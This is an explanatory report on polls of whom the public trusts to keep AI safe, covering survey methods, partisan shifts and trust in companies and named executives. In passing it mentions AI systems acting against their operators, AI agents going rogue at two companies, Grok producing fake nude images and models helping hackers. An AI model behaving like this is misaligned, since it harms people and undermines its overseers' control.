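# Whom the public trusts to make AI safe, and why it matters for governance

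## What does it mean to trust someone with AI safety, and how do polls measure it?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them. Most people can neither do this work nor inspect it, so they depend on whoever does. Since about 2018, pollsters have asked the public whom it would rather depend on: the companies that build AI, their founders, national governments, foreign powers, international bodies or independent experts. The results bear on who should write and enforce the rules, but they conflict. One American broadcaster's polls found that people trusted the tech industry most to regulate AI, then about six months later that they saw it as a greater threat to the country than big government. Before concluding from such figures that opinion has changed,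 it helps to know what "trust" means in each question and how the pollster asked it.

### Trust and what earns it

Much research on trust starts from the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. The last condition separates trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. Likewise, someone who uses a chatbot only because she expects a regulator to fine the company for cutting corners is trusting the regulator. Trust also requires more than predictability. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish whoever brings him bad news, but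 they won't trust him with it.

Trustworthiness is the quality in the trusted party that makes it deserve trust. Mayer and colleagues traced it to ability, benevolence (goodwill) and integrity. Ability means having the skills the task requires. A government agency that has to judge whether a new AI model could help someone break into a power grid lacks ability if it employs nobody who can run the test, however good its intentions. Goodwill means wanting to do right by the truster even when profit doesn't require it. If a company learns that its chatbot deepens the distress of a small number of users, people who credit the company with goodwill expect it to fix the problem unprompted, even if the fix would make the product less popular. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts. A developer shows it by publishing a rule against releasing models that fail certain safety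 tests, and then holding back a failed model while a rival launches.

People may see one of these qualities in an institution without seeing the others. Someone may think that an AI company has the best engineers in the world but expect it to put sales first. Ability is also specific to a field, so people who trust the military to defend the country may not trust it to write software rules. Poll answers partly reflect the respondent too, because people differ in what Mayer and colleagues called the propensity to trust, a general readiness to rely on others before knowing anything about them.

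Their model describes one individual trusting another inside an organisation. Polls about AI extend it to "Congress" or "the tech industry", so we also need to distinguish institutional trust from personal trust. Institutional trust is trust in an organisation or a set of rules, whoever holds office in it. Personal trust is trust in a particular individual, such as a founder, because of who people take him or her to be. The sociologist Max Weber drew a related distinction between authority based on a leader's extraordinary qualities and authority based on rules and offices. Independent oversight is a check on AI developers by a body that they do not control and cannot dismiss. It reduces how much people have to trust the developers, but it requires them to trust the overseer.

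Pollsters rarely say which ground of trust they are asking about, but their wording often indicates it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how confident Americans were in February 2026 in the government to regulate AI "effectively" and in companies to develop and use it "responsibly". The government question is mostly about ability, while the company question leans towards goodwill and integrity, so comparing the two percentages means comparing answers to different questions.

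### Whom the polls name

Polls vary widely in which people and institutions they ask about. Some American polls ask only about domestic actors: the tech industry, state governments, Congress and the president. Others separate regulatory agencies from politicians, or name specific companies such as Google and Microsoft. Pollsters have also asked about the United Nations, the European Union, the military, intelligence agencies, university researchers, non-profit researchers, scientific associations and technology journalists. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, included the Chinese military and compared the researchers' answers with those of the American public. Some polls include individual founders and chief executives.

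Poll results depend on which actors respondents can choose from. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults, offered international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations as possible decision-makers on advanced AI. They took the top three places, and the companies came fourth. A poll that offers only politicians and industry cannot record a preference for scientists.

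### Four ways of asking

In the simplest format, respondents rate each actor separately, usually on a four-point scale from a great deal of confidence to none. The shares of respondents who trust each actor need not add up to 100%, because a person can trust all of them or none. Ratings show the level of trust, which is what most readers want to know, but respondents can score every actor highly.

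Choosing one actor from a list forces a ranking and throws the level away. The poll that Fox News (2025) ran in December of that year is a good case to work through. Interviewers reached 1,001 registered voters and asked whom they "trust most to regulate" AI in the United States. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. Another 11% said that nobody should regulate it, and 1% did not know. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

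A headline saying the tech industry came first would be accurate but misleading, because about 72% of voters chose something else. The industry led the states by two points, and the margin of error on the gap between two such shares is about four and a half points in a sample of this size, so the order of the top three could easily be chance. The list also split government into three options while keeping the industry as one. Together, the government options drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share. If the pollsters had offered Google, OpenAI and Microsoft separately and "the government" as one option, government would very probably have finished far ahead. But one cannot simply add the government shares together, because a voter who picked her state may trust Washington less than she trusts the companies.

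A forced-choice question also hides reluctance. Someone who distrusts every name on the list can still pick the least bad one, and her answer looks the same as an enthusiast's. The rest of the poll suggests that few voters were enthusiastic about giving anyone a free hand, since 80% of them preferred careful development of AI to a rapid advance to stay ahead of China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), the broadcaster's own write-up, sensibly described voters as divided.

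Five months later the same pollsters switched format. Fox News (2026) asked how much responsibility each of three actors should have for regulating AI, one at a time. The tech industry and the federal government both got 85% for "a great deal" or "some", and state governments got 81%. The new format could explain the rise from 28% to 85% without much change in voters' views. For "a great deal" alone, the industry got 54%, the federal government 51% and the states 39%, so the states went from two points behind the industry in December to fifteen behind. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that slightly more voters put the duty on the tech side, but the three-point gap is no larger than the poll's margin of error for a single figure. Responsibility also differs from trust, since people can hold a factory responsible for cleaning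 up its own spill without trusting it to do so.

Polls that offer only two options give the starkest results. In June 2026, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, up from 35% in 2019, while 47% chose big government, down from 58%. One of the two answers nearly always gets close to a majority, which may reflect only dislike of the other.

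The choice of which options a poll compares matters as much. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% the states, with 33% unsure. But when Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the big technology companies, asked whether states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", 57% agreed, while 24% preferred a ban that would spare companies a patchwork of rules. These results are compatible, since a person may want the federal government to lead and still object to it blocking state laws. The Tech Oversight question also presented local needs as the reason for state laws and convenience for companies as the reason for a ban.

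A conjoint experiment measures preferences indirectly. Researchers invent proposals for governing AI and have a computer choose each feature at random, such as whether government or industry runs the scheme and whether it is national or international. Respondents see two proposals side by side, pick one, and repeat this with new pairs. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can attribute a difference in how often people pick proposals with and without a feature to the feature itself. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report such an experiment in seven countries, in which respondents also scored each proposal from 1 to 7. Even proposals with less popular features scored above the midpoint, suggesting that people found them acceptable too.

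The gap is an average, so it doesn't show how many people hold each preference. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that the average effect of a feature can point the opposite way from what most people want. In an invented example, five people compare schemes that differ in who runs them (government or industry) and in whether inspections are public or secret. Three care mainly about public inspections and, where these are equal, mildly prefer industry. The other two care most that government runs the scheme, and use inspections only to break ties.

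If a coin toss decides between identical schemes, then over many random pairs each of the three picks industry-run schemes 62.5% of the time and government-run ones 37.5%, a gap of 25 points for industry. Each of the two picks government-run schemes 75% of the time and industry-run ones 25%, a gap of 50 points for government. The average over all five is (2 × 50 − 3 × 25) / 5, or 5 points in favour of government, even though three of the five prefer industry. A conjoint gives strong preferences more weight than mild ones, which may or may not be a flaw, depending on what one wants to know.

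### Who answers, and how firmly

Some people in any sample have no view, and how many of them show up in the results depends largely on whether the pollster makes it easy to say so. On Fox News's December question, 1% answered "don't know". On the Annenberg Public Policy Center's, 33% did, including 42% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Dropping the undecided raises the federal government's share in the Annenberg survey from 52% to 78%. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) describes another survey, from 2018, that asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Half of the respondents did not know or would not answer.

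People without a view may also make one up on the spot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their answers to four AI questions correlated at 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. One question asked about AI's expected effect on the country. The share expecting harm barely moved, from 42% to 39%, but individual answers correlated at only 0.64. Some people will have changed their answers because they learned something, and others because they answered a little differently on another day. The centre did not repeat its question on who should regulate AI, but a third of the sample was unsure, so there is no reason to expect more stable answers.

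Wording can easily sway loosely held opinions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research and policy, lists common sources of bias, including respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they hear, the order of questions and answers, and the framing of the subject. Respondents may also have different things in mind. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, contrasted two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. Pew asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited, and those who felt more concerned outnumbered those who felt more excited five to one.

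The polls also choose their samples differently. Fox News drew names at random from a national file of registered voters, which leaves out adults who have not registered. Annenberg recruits its panel by random selection. Lundgren and Tallberg used a survey company to fill quotas by age, gender and education. This method is cheaper, and it works if the people who fill a quota think like others in the same group. That assumption is reasonable for most topics but may be weaker for AI, because people who answer online surveys are comfortable online.

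A poll's sponsor can also influence its results through the wording and order of the questions. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, first asked how concerned they were that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans. Some 83% were at least somewhat concerned. The next question described a plan, which it said President Trump was considering, for the government to test AI systems before release, and 77% were in favour. That figure may well be close to the truth, but support may have been higher because respondents had just been asked about terrorists and told that their president might back the plan. The Bryson Gillette poll appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its respondents first read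 long descriptions of what such systems could do, with a note that critics warn of "extreme risks" and proponents expect "enormous benefits". The results show what people think after a short briefing by an interested party, which is useful to know but is not the same as general public opinion. Both sponsors published the full wording of many of their questions, so readers can judge its influence for themselves.

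### The 2018 baseline

The survey by Zhang and Dafoe avoided several of these problems and is still the natural starting point for comparisons. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018, choosing panel members who matched a random sample of the population on key characteristics. Respondents rated their confidence in various actors to develop AI "in the best interests of the public", wording that concerns goodwill more than skill. They then rated their confidence in a slightly different set of actors to manage AI's development and use. To keep the task short, each respondent saw five actors chosen at random from each list, the first of which had 15 entries and the second 13.

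The full results are in the questionnaire published by GovAI, the Oxford research centre where both authors worked. The table gives the share of respondents with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in selected actors.

| Actor | To develop AI | To manage AI | "I don't know" (develop / manage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | not asked | 15% / – |
| US military | 49% | not asked | 12% / – |
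| Tech companies | 44% | 42% | 12% / 13% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% | 11% / 15% |
| Intergovernmental research bodies (e.g. CERN) | 41% | 37% | 19% / 18% |
| Non-profit AI research (e.g. OpenAI) | 40% | not asked | 23% / – |
| Partnership on AI (firms, academics, civil society) | not asked | 39% | – / 19% |
| US civilian or federal government | 30% | 27% | 14% / 13% |
| United Nations | not asked | 29% | – / 13% |
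| Facebook | 19% | 21% | 13% / 13% |

Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the military to develop AI, but only about half had confidence in each. Facebook came last on both lists, and 41% had no confidence at all in it to develop AI. The survey came soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified to Congress about it in April. But Zhang and Dafoe had found the same distrust in a pilot study in July 2017, so the scandal cannot be the whole explanation.

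Respondents answered "I don't know" more often about unfamiliar organizations, although they could open a short explanation. The one for OpenAI described it as a non-profit "that seeks to develop safe AI", a flattering description that may have influenced answers. Trust to manage AI was 42% for "tech companies" in general, higher than for any of the five firms asked about by name and 15 points higher than for the federal government.

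## Do people trust the companies that build AI?

Most Americans and Britons do not trust the companies that build AI. The clearest recent American figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. The pollsters asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies, without naming any. Of those polled, 3% had a lot of trust, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all.

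Eight years earlier, in the survey by Zhang and Dafoe, 44% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to develop AI in the public's interest. The drop to 24% is hard to interpret because the earlier question was about companies and the later one was about their leaders. In addition, 12% answered "I don't know" in 2018, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no rating. Pew Research Center's results are easier to compare because it asked the same question twice. In both 2024 and February 2026, 59% of adults had not too much or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So if trust has fallen since 2018, most of the fall came either before 2024 or after February 2026.

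### How wording moves the American figures

Two more polls help show how much the question matters. Demand Progress, a campaign group, published *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of likely voters. Ludwig's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reported a figure from Pew's November survey.

| Poll | Respondents | Whom and what the question concerned | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
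| Demand Progress, 24–25 November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Technology companies developing AI, to "adequately prioritize safety" | 12% trust, 70% distrust, 19% unsure |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | US companies, to "develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% not too much or no confidence |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some trust, 74% not so much or none |
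| Ludwig, November 2026 | US adults | Tech company leaders, to act in the public's best interests | 33% confidence |

The share of people who trust the companies is twice as high in the Quinnipiac poll as in the Demand Progress poll, but the share who distrust them is almost the same. The difference comes mainly from people without a firm view. Nearly a fifth of the Demand Progress sample was unsure, and some of them would presumably have answered "some" in the Quinnipiac poll. The word "adequately" in the Demand Progress question probably also lowered trust by a few points, since voters who think the companies take some care, but not enough, have to answer "distrust". Demand Progress is a campaign group, so its poll deserves suspicion, but Quinnipiac University's poll found slightly more distrust.

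Distrust also seems to grow as the question moves closer to the people who build AI. Pew's February question was the broadest, since "U.S. companies" that "develop and use" AI include a bank with a chatbot on its website. In that poll, 59% had little or no confidence in such companies, compared with 70% when the question was about technology companies that develop AI and 74% when it was about the leaders of AI companies. Pew's November question concerned tech leaders in general, so the 33% may well overstate trust in the heads of AI firms. Even so, Ludwig reported that it was lower than the figure for any other group in the survey. Distrust was also high for named individuals in a CNBC poll that TechSpot described, where at least 65% of 18- to 34-year-olds distrusted each of nine tech bosses to act responsibly on AI.

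Four polls are too few to prove the pattern, especially as they ran in different months and offered different answers.

### Why Republicans and Democrats drew apart

Pew's overall figure stayed at 59% because opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats cancelled out. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the companies, including people who lean towards each party. By February 2026, the Republican figure had fallen to 53% and the Democratic figure had risen to 65%, widening the gap from one point to 12.

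The Axios Harris Poll 100, run by the news outlet Axios and the polling company The Harris Poll, scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America. In May 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024. These numbers match the earlier poll's only by coincidence, because points on a reputation scale are not percentages of people. But two pollsters asking different questions found a shift in the same direction over the same two years, so question wording is unlikely to explain it. The gaps for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X also widened.

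The White House changed hands between the two sets of figures, and Axios suggested that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring people in his own party. Pew's survey fits this explanation. Republicans also became less sceptical of the government's ability to regulate AI while Democrats became more so, as we would expect if voters judged both the regulator and the industry partly by who is in power. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said Big Tech had leaned left in his company's data for a decade before nearly all the AI firms moved right. He linked the move to the firms' innovation and market dominance.

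Another possible cause is fear for jobs. In the Harris data, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages. Axios linked this gap to age, because younger voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. But age explains less than this suggests. Among Gen Z, 42% expected harm, against 33% of millennials, the least worried generation. If Gen Z's share of Democrats were ten points larger than its share of Republicans, and millennials' share were ten points smaller, age alone would put the Democratic figure only 0.9 points above the Republican one (0.1 × (42 − 33)). The actual gap was eight points.

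Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most useful case for choosing between these explanations. It sells much the same kind of product as OpenAI, so if worries about jobs or data centres drove the partisan gap, Anthropic should have one too. But its gap was only 1 point, and it ranked 15th while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The gap seems to depend less on AI itself than on how a company stands with the president. But this is an inference from one company, and a reputation score covers far more than safety. People in both parties may simply like Anthropic's products.

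Axios also noted that AI companies with narrower partisan gaps generally had higher scores. That need not mean the public rewards neutrality, since a company that loses one party's goodwill will have both a wider gap and a lower average.

If party loyalty to the president is the main cause, the gap between the parties should narrow or reverse under a Democratic president who is friendly to the industry. For now, distrust of the companies is common in both parties. More than half of Republicans in Pew's survey had little or no confidence in them. In the Demand Progress poll, 58% of Republicans, 78% of Democrats and 75% of independents distrusted them to prioritise safety. Politicians of either party who speak for the companies are therefore arguing against most of their own voters.

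### Britain: disliked, but not like tobacco

British polls have more often asked whether people like AI companies than whether they trust them. In YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025), which surveyed 5,697 adults that January, 18% had a favourable view of companies that create AI models, 40% had an unfavourable view, 30% chose neither, and 11% did not know.

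YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported that by autumn 2026 most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, put the share who "aren't fans" at three in five. Unfavourable opinion had risen by around 20 points in less than two years, which is a large increase. In January 2025, however, about four in ten had no view either way, and many of them may have formed an opinion for the first time as AI became harder to ignore. The rise therefore need not mean that people who once liked the companies turned against them.

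Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than AI firms in YouGov's comparison of industries. In an earlier YouGov (2026) survey of 2,051 adults in June, 77% had an unfavourable view of tobacco companies, 62% of water and energy suppliers and 57% of social media companies. If three in five Britons dislike AI firms, those firms are about as unpopular as water and energy suppliers. The industries differ more in the share of people with a *very* unfavourable view, which was 63% for tobacco companies but only 27% for utilities or social media companies.

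Many Britons apparently rely on AI even though they dislike the companies that sell it. *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, found that 74% of British consumers had used AI recently, but 14% were comfortable with AI that acts fully on its own.

Use and dislike may still be related. In YouGov's June survey, 67% of people who spent up to half an hour a day on social media had an unfavourable view of social media companies, compared with 36% of those who spent more than four hours. Either familiarity softens opinions or people who dislike the companies stay away, and a single survey can't show which. If AI follows the same pattern, the most hostile people will be those with the least experience of it. In December 2025, YouGov found that 37% of British adults never used AI and 34% used it frequently. No business sector in that survey had more people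 trusting its use of AI than distrusting it, so British doubts extend beyond the firms that make the models.

In the June survey, 46% of people who voted for Reform UK, a right-wing party, in the 2024 election had an unfavourable view of social media companies, compared with 57% of Conservative voters, 63% of Labour voters and 74% of Green voters. British voters thus divide over social media companies in the same direction as Americans do over AI. A single survey can't show whether this division is new, but it suggests that a change of president is not the only thing that can put the left at odds with the tech industry.

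### Other countries

International surveys find more trust, partly because they ask about something narrower. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, 48% agreed that they trusted AI-using companies to protect their personal data, compared with 47% in 2024 and 50% in 2023. Ipsos changed the list of countries over the years, so these small differences mean little, and the safest reading is that roughly half agreed each year.

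Half is twice the share of Americans who trust AI company leaders, but the two questions are very different. Ipsos asked about companies that *use* AI, which include supermarkets and insurers. It also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to attract agreement. Guarding personal data is also a familiar duty, with laws behind it in many countries, and respondents can picture what it requires of a company more easily than they can with "safety". City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss* reported from the EY survey that 43% of British respondents trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively, and 41% trusted governments. So when the question is about data, trust in companies is close to the international figure even in a country where most people think badly of AI firms.

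The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a larger survey, with 48,340 people in 47 countries. The results that Stanford HAI reproduced concern trust in AI tools at work. In 2025, 53% of employees trusted AI at work. The share was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and much higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where more than 80% regularly used AI at work. Online samples in poorer countries overrepresent young, urban and educated people, and the Nigerian respondents were far more urban and educated than the country's population. The researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment can't supply the views of people who are never online.

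People can trust a tool without trusting its maker. An accountant in Lagos can learn when to rely on a chatbot by checking its sums against her own, but she can't find out this way whether the company tested the model for its ability to help criminals, or what it did with the results. The high figures from India and Nigeria show that people there find AI useful and dependable in their daily work, but they are weak evidence about whom those people would trust to keep it safe.

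### Unable or unwilling?

People who tell a pollster they don't trust AI companies may think the companies want to keep their models under control but don't know how, or that the companies know how but will cut corners when a rival is about to launch. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the first is a doubt about ability and the second a doubt about goodwill or integrity. Quinnipiac's 74% includes people with either doubt or both.

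YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Britons on 25 September how much confidence they had in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and to keep people from using the models to hack confidential data. The question is about ability, so someone who thinks the companies mean well could still answer "none". A week later, Hale summed up a batch of YouGov polls as showing that Britons neither like nor trust the companies. Almost three quarters of EY's respondents worried that hackers could breach AI systems.

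When Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. A company that can't stop its models from going astray has failed to control them. If a model helps a criminal, the company may also have failed at control, or it may have known about the danger and sold the product anyway. Some respondents might even have been thinking of the companies' own leaders as the humans who would do harm. So the poll shows which harm worries more people, but not what they think is wrong with the companies.

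The evidence about motives is more direct. In the Demand Progress poll, 70% of likely voters distrusted companies to make safety a high enough priority, which is a matter of will. Pew's November question, about acting in the public's best interests, also mainly concerns motives, and only a third of Americans were confident that companies would do so.

King's College London's *AI and the future of work* describes a survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over, which Opinium carried out between 16 and 22 April 2026. The university's summary, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, reports that 65% of the public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, rather than to workers or society as a whole. So did 58% of employers, who have less reason than most to be hostile to business. People can expect this without accusing the companies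 of bad intentions, since a well-meaning company can still make its shareholders rich, but it gives them little reason to believe that the companies are working on their behalf.

People raise the same subject in open-ended interviews. In 2026 YouGov had an AI program interview Americans about AI, and 32% talked about corporate responsibility. Their comments, most of them negative, covered developers' intentions, pursuit of profit and openness about what their products can't do. In a British version, YouGov asked more than 1,200 adults what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and worries about trust, control and misuse stood out. These results shouldn't be taken as national opinion, since YouGov said that its British participants had opted in and were not representative. But people willing to discuss AI with an AI interviewer are probably friendlier to the technology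 than average, which makes their criticism more telling.

People can respect an AI company's engineering, believe it is sincere about safety, and still conclude that nobody there knows how to guarantee safety. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), which tested statements about American AI companies, found that the most positive associations were with access to information and scientific research, which are both about usefulness. But making a chatbot helpful takes a different skill from keeping it from helping a hacker.

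Doubts about a company's motives and doubts about its ability call for different responses. If people suspect its motives, the company can give up some freedom, for instance by accepting inspections or penalties that make cutting corners expensive. Promises will do little, because people already doubt its intentions. If people doubt its ability, penalties can't make it competent, so it has to show that its controls work or hold back the models it can't control. Independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans supported in the Quinnipiac poll even if they slowed development, could help with both, if the people applying them can tell a working safeguard from a failed one.

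## Do people trust the founders and chief executives they can name?

Few Americans trust any particular AI leader to handle the technology responsibly, but much of what pollsters report as distrust is unfamiliarity. Ludwig reported that confidence in tech company leaders as a group is also low, but people can have a feeling about that group without knowing any of its members. They need to have heard of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to answer a question about him, and half of American adults have not. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are the exceptions, since most Americans have a view of both.

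### How many people know them

Between 21 and 23 April 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults for their opinion of four technology executives, with the option to say they were not familiar with the person. It published a page on each man. Three of the headlines are about how many people don't know who he is: *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026). The fourth is *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026).

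| Executive, as the question described him | Not familiar | Neither favourable nor unfavourable | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX, X) | 2% | 16% | 34% | 47% |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 31% | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 45% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 50% | 24% | 12% | 13% |

Only about a quarter of adults leaned positive or negative on Amodei, and they split almost evenly. Negative views of Altman outnumbered positive ones by about three to two, and the ratio was reversed for Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that AI runs on. The survey's description of Musk left out xAI, the AI company he founded, so respondents were rating him as the owner of a car maker, a rocket company and a social network.

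Polls on Altman show how much such ratings vary. For the earliest, in June 2025, Public Policy Polling interviewed 541 registered voters. Tech Oversight (2025), the campaign group that later polled voters on state AI laws, published the results. Morning Consult ran a second poll for the group that December, with 1,800 voters. On its undated page *Sam Altman*, YouGov first counts how many people have heard of him.

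| Poll | Favourable | Unfavourable | No leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight, June 2025 | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | 18% | 28% | 55% (31% not familiar, 24% neither) |
| YouGov, undated | 16% | 26% | 58% (43% had not heard of him, 15% neutral) |

Verasight and YouGov found nearly the same share of people with no leaning, but they divide that group differently. Some people who told Verasight "neither" had probably never heard of Altman and picked the middle of the scale. The June 2025 poll, Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), is the outlier. It introduced the names as "several executives of big tech companies" and began with Zuckerberg, whom 74% viewed unfavourably. Six months later, Morning Consult found 49% unfavourable to him. He had been famous for years, so opinion of him is unlikely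 to have improved so much so quickly. The difference more likely comes from the small sample, the way the pollsters reached people and the label "big tech".

None of these four polls can show the effect of Musk's lawsuit against Altman over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, unless YouGov's undated figures are recent. Axios (2026) listed the jury's deliberations for the week of 18 May, more than three weeks after Verasight finished interviewing.

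### A poll with no room for "don't know"

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a poll of Americans aged 18 to 34. Respondents answered the question "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" for each of nine executives (Wilkins 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). The sample was 1,088 people (Lahiri 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust*).

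Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. According to TechSpot, Altman followed with 31%, Musk with 30%, Zuckerberg with 29%, Sundar Pichai of Google with 26% and Amodei with 24%. Huang came between Zuckerberg and Pichai. The bottom two were Peter Thiel (21%) and Alex Karp (19%), the chairman and chief executive of Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the Pentagon and the immigration authorities. Only 8% of these young adults thought AI should go unregulated.

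For six of the nine executives, press reports give both the share of respondents who trusted him and the share who did not, and each pair adds up to exactly 100%. Either the poll offered no "don't know" option or CNBC left those answers out of the percentages. A missing option is more likely to have distorted the results, because people who had never heard of Amodei would have had to say whether they trusted him.

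Verasight's figures help show how such a question affects a little-known person's score. Suppose everyone with a favourable view of Amodei says "trust", everyone with an unfavourable view says "don't trust", and those in the middle split evenly. He then gets about 12 points of trust from people with a favourable view and 12 from those in the middle. If the half of the public who don't know him all answer "don't trust", his score is 24%, which is what CNBC reported. The same calculation gives Altman 30%, one point below his actual score. If the people who don't know Amodei split evenly instead, his score would be about 49%.

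For Musk the method predicts 42%, far above his actual 30%, probably because young adults like him less than older adults do. For Huang it predicts 31%, which is slightly too high. The match for Amodei is therefore not proof, and it assumes that liking someone means trusting them and that adults of all ages share the views of those under 35. But it shows that a report of 76% distrust can arise when only 13% of people dislike him.

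Unfamiliarity would also explain why the two polls ranked the executives differently. On balance, Verasight's respondents viewed Huang favourably, Amodei neutrally and Altman unfavourably, but in the CNBC poll Altman ranked above both. A forced question favours famous people because they have at least some admirers, while almost nobody picks a stranger. Another possible explanation is that young adults know these executives better than older people do and dislike what they know. TechSpot also pointed to recent incidents of AI agents going rogue at Anthropic, but OpenAI had a similar incident and Altman still came second.

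It is reasonable not to trust someone you have never heard of, so the CNBC figures are a fair count of how many young Americans trust each executive but don't reliably show how many actively distrust him. Press coverage confused the two. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) left out of its headline that the respondents were all under 35, although the article made this clear. Wilkins's headline described a lack of trust as passionate hatred, which the poll did not measure.

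The distinction matters to the executives too. Someone who has never heard of Amodei may form her first opinion from the next news story about him, but it will take more to change the mind of someone who distrusts Zuckerberg based on what she already knows about him.

### Musk and the parties

Musk's ratings are hard to interpret for a different reason, because almost everyone knows him and few people judge him on AI alone. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), which surveyed 1,133 American citizens in January, 34% had a favourable view of him, the same share as Verasight found in April. An undated YouGov page, *Elon Musk*, gives 35%. The January questionnaire listed the Musk question after a series of questions on harmful uses of AI, including fake nude images like those that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced. His favourable rating was still about the same as in the other polls,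 so opinions of him seem firm.

Opinions of Musk divide mostly by party. In the January survey, 67% of Republicans viewed him favourably, compared with 26% of independents and 8% of Democrats, and 72% of Democrats had a very unfavourable view. Pew Research Center had described the same split after the 2024 election, when Musk was close to Trump. Among Republicans, 59% called him a visionary and 52% called him brilliant, compared with 9% and 7% of Democrats. In contrast, 62% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans called him corrupt.

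In these polls, words like "visionary" and "brilliant" come closest to the extraordinary qualities in Weber's account of charisma. But people who admire Musk do not necessarily want him to have power. When YouGov asked how much influence he should have in the Trump administration, 13% of Republicans said "a lot", 42% said "a little" and 22% said "none at all". Even if all of that 13% liked him, they would be only about a fifth of his Republican admirers.

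The question was about government in general, and a Republican might want Musk out of Washington but still in charge of his AI company. But the result shows that a favourable rating overstates how much authority people would give a leader. Pollsters who want to measure trust need to ask about the specific thing a leader would be trusted with.

### Believing the warning, doubting the man

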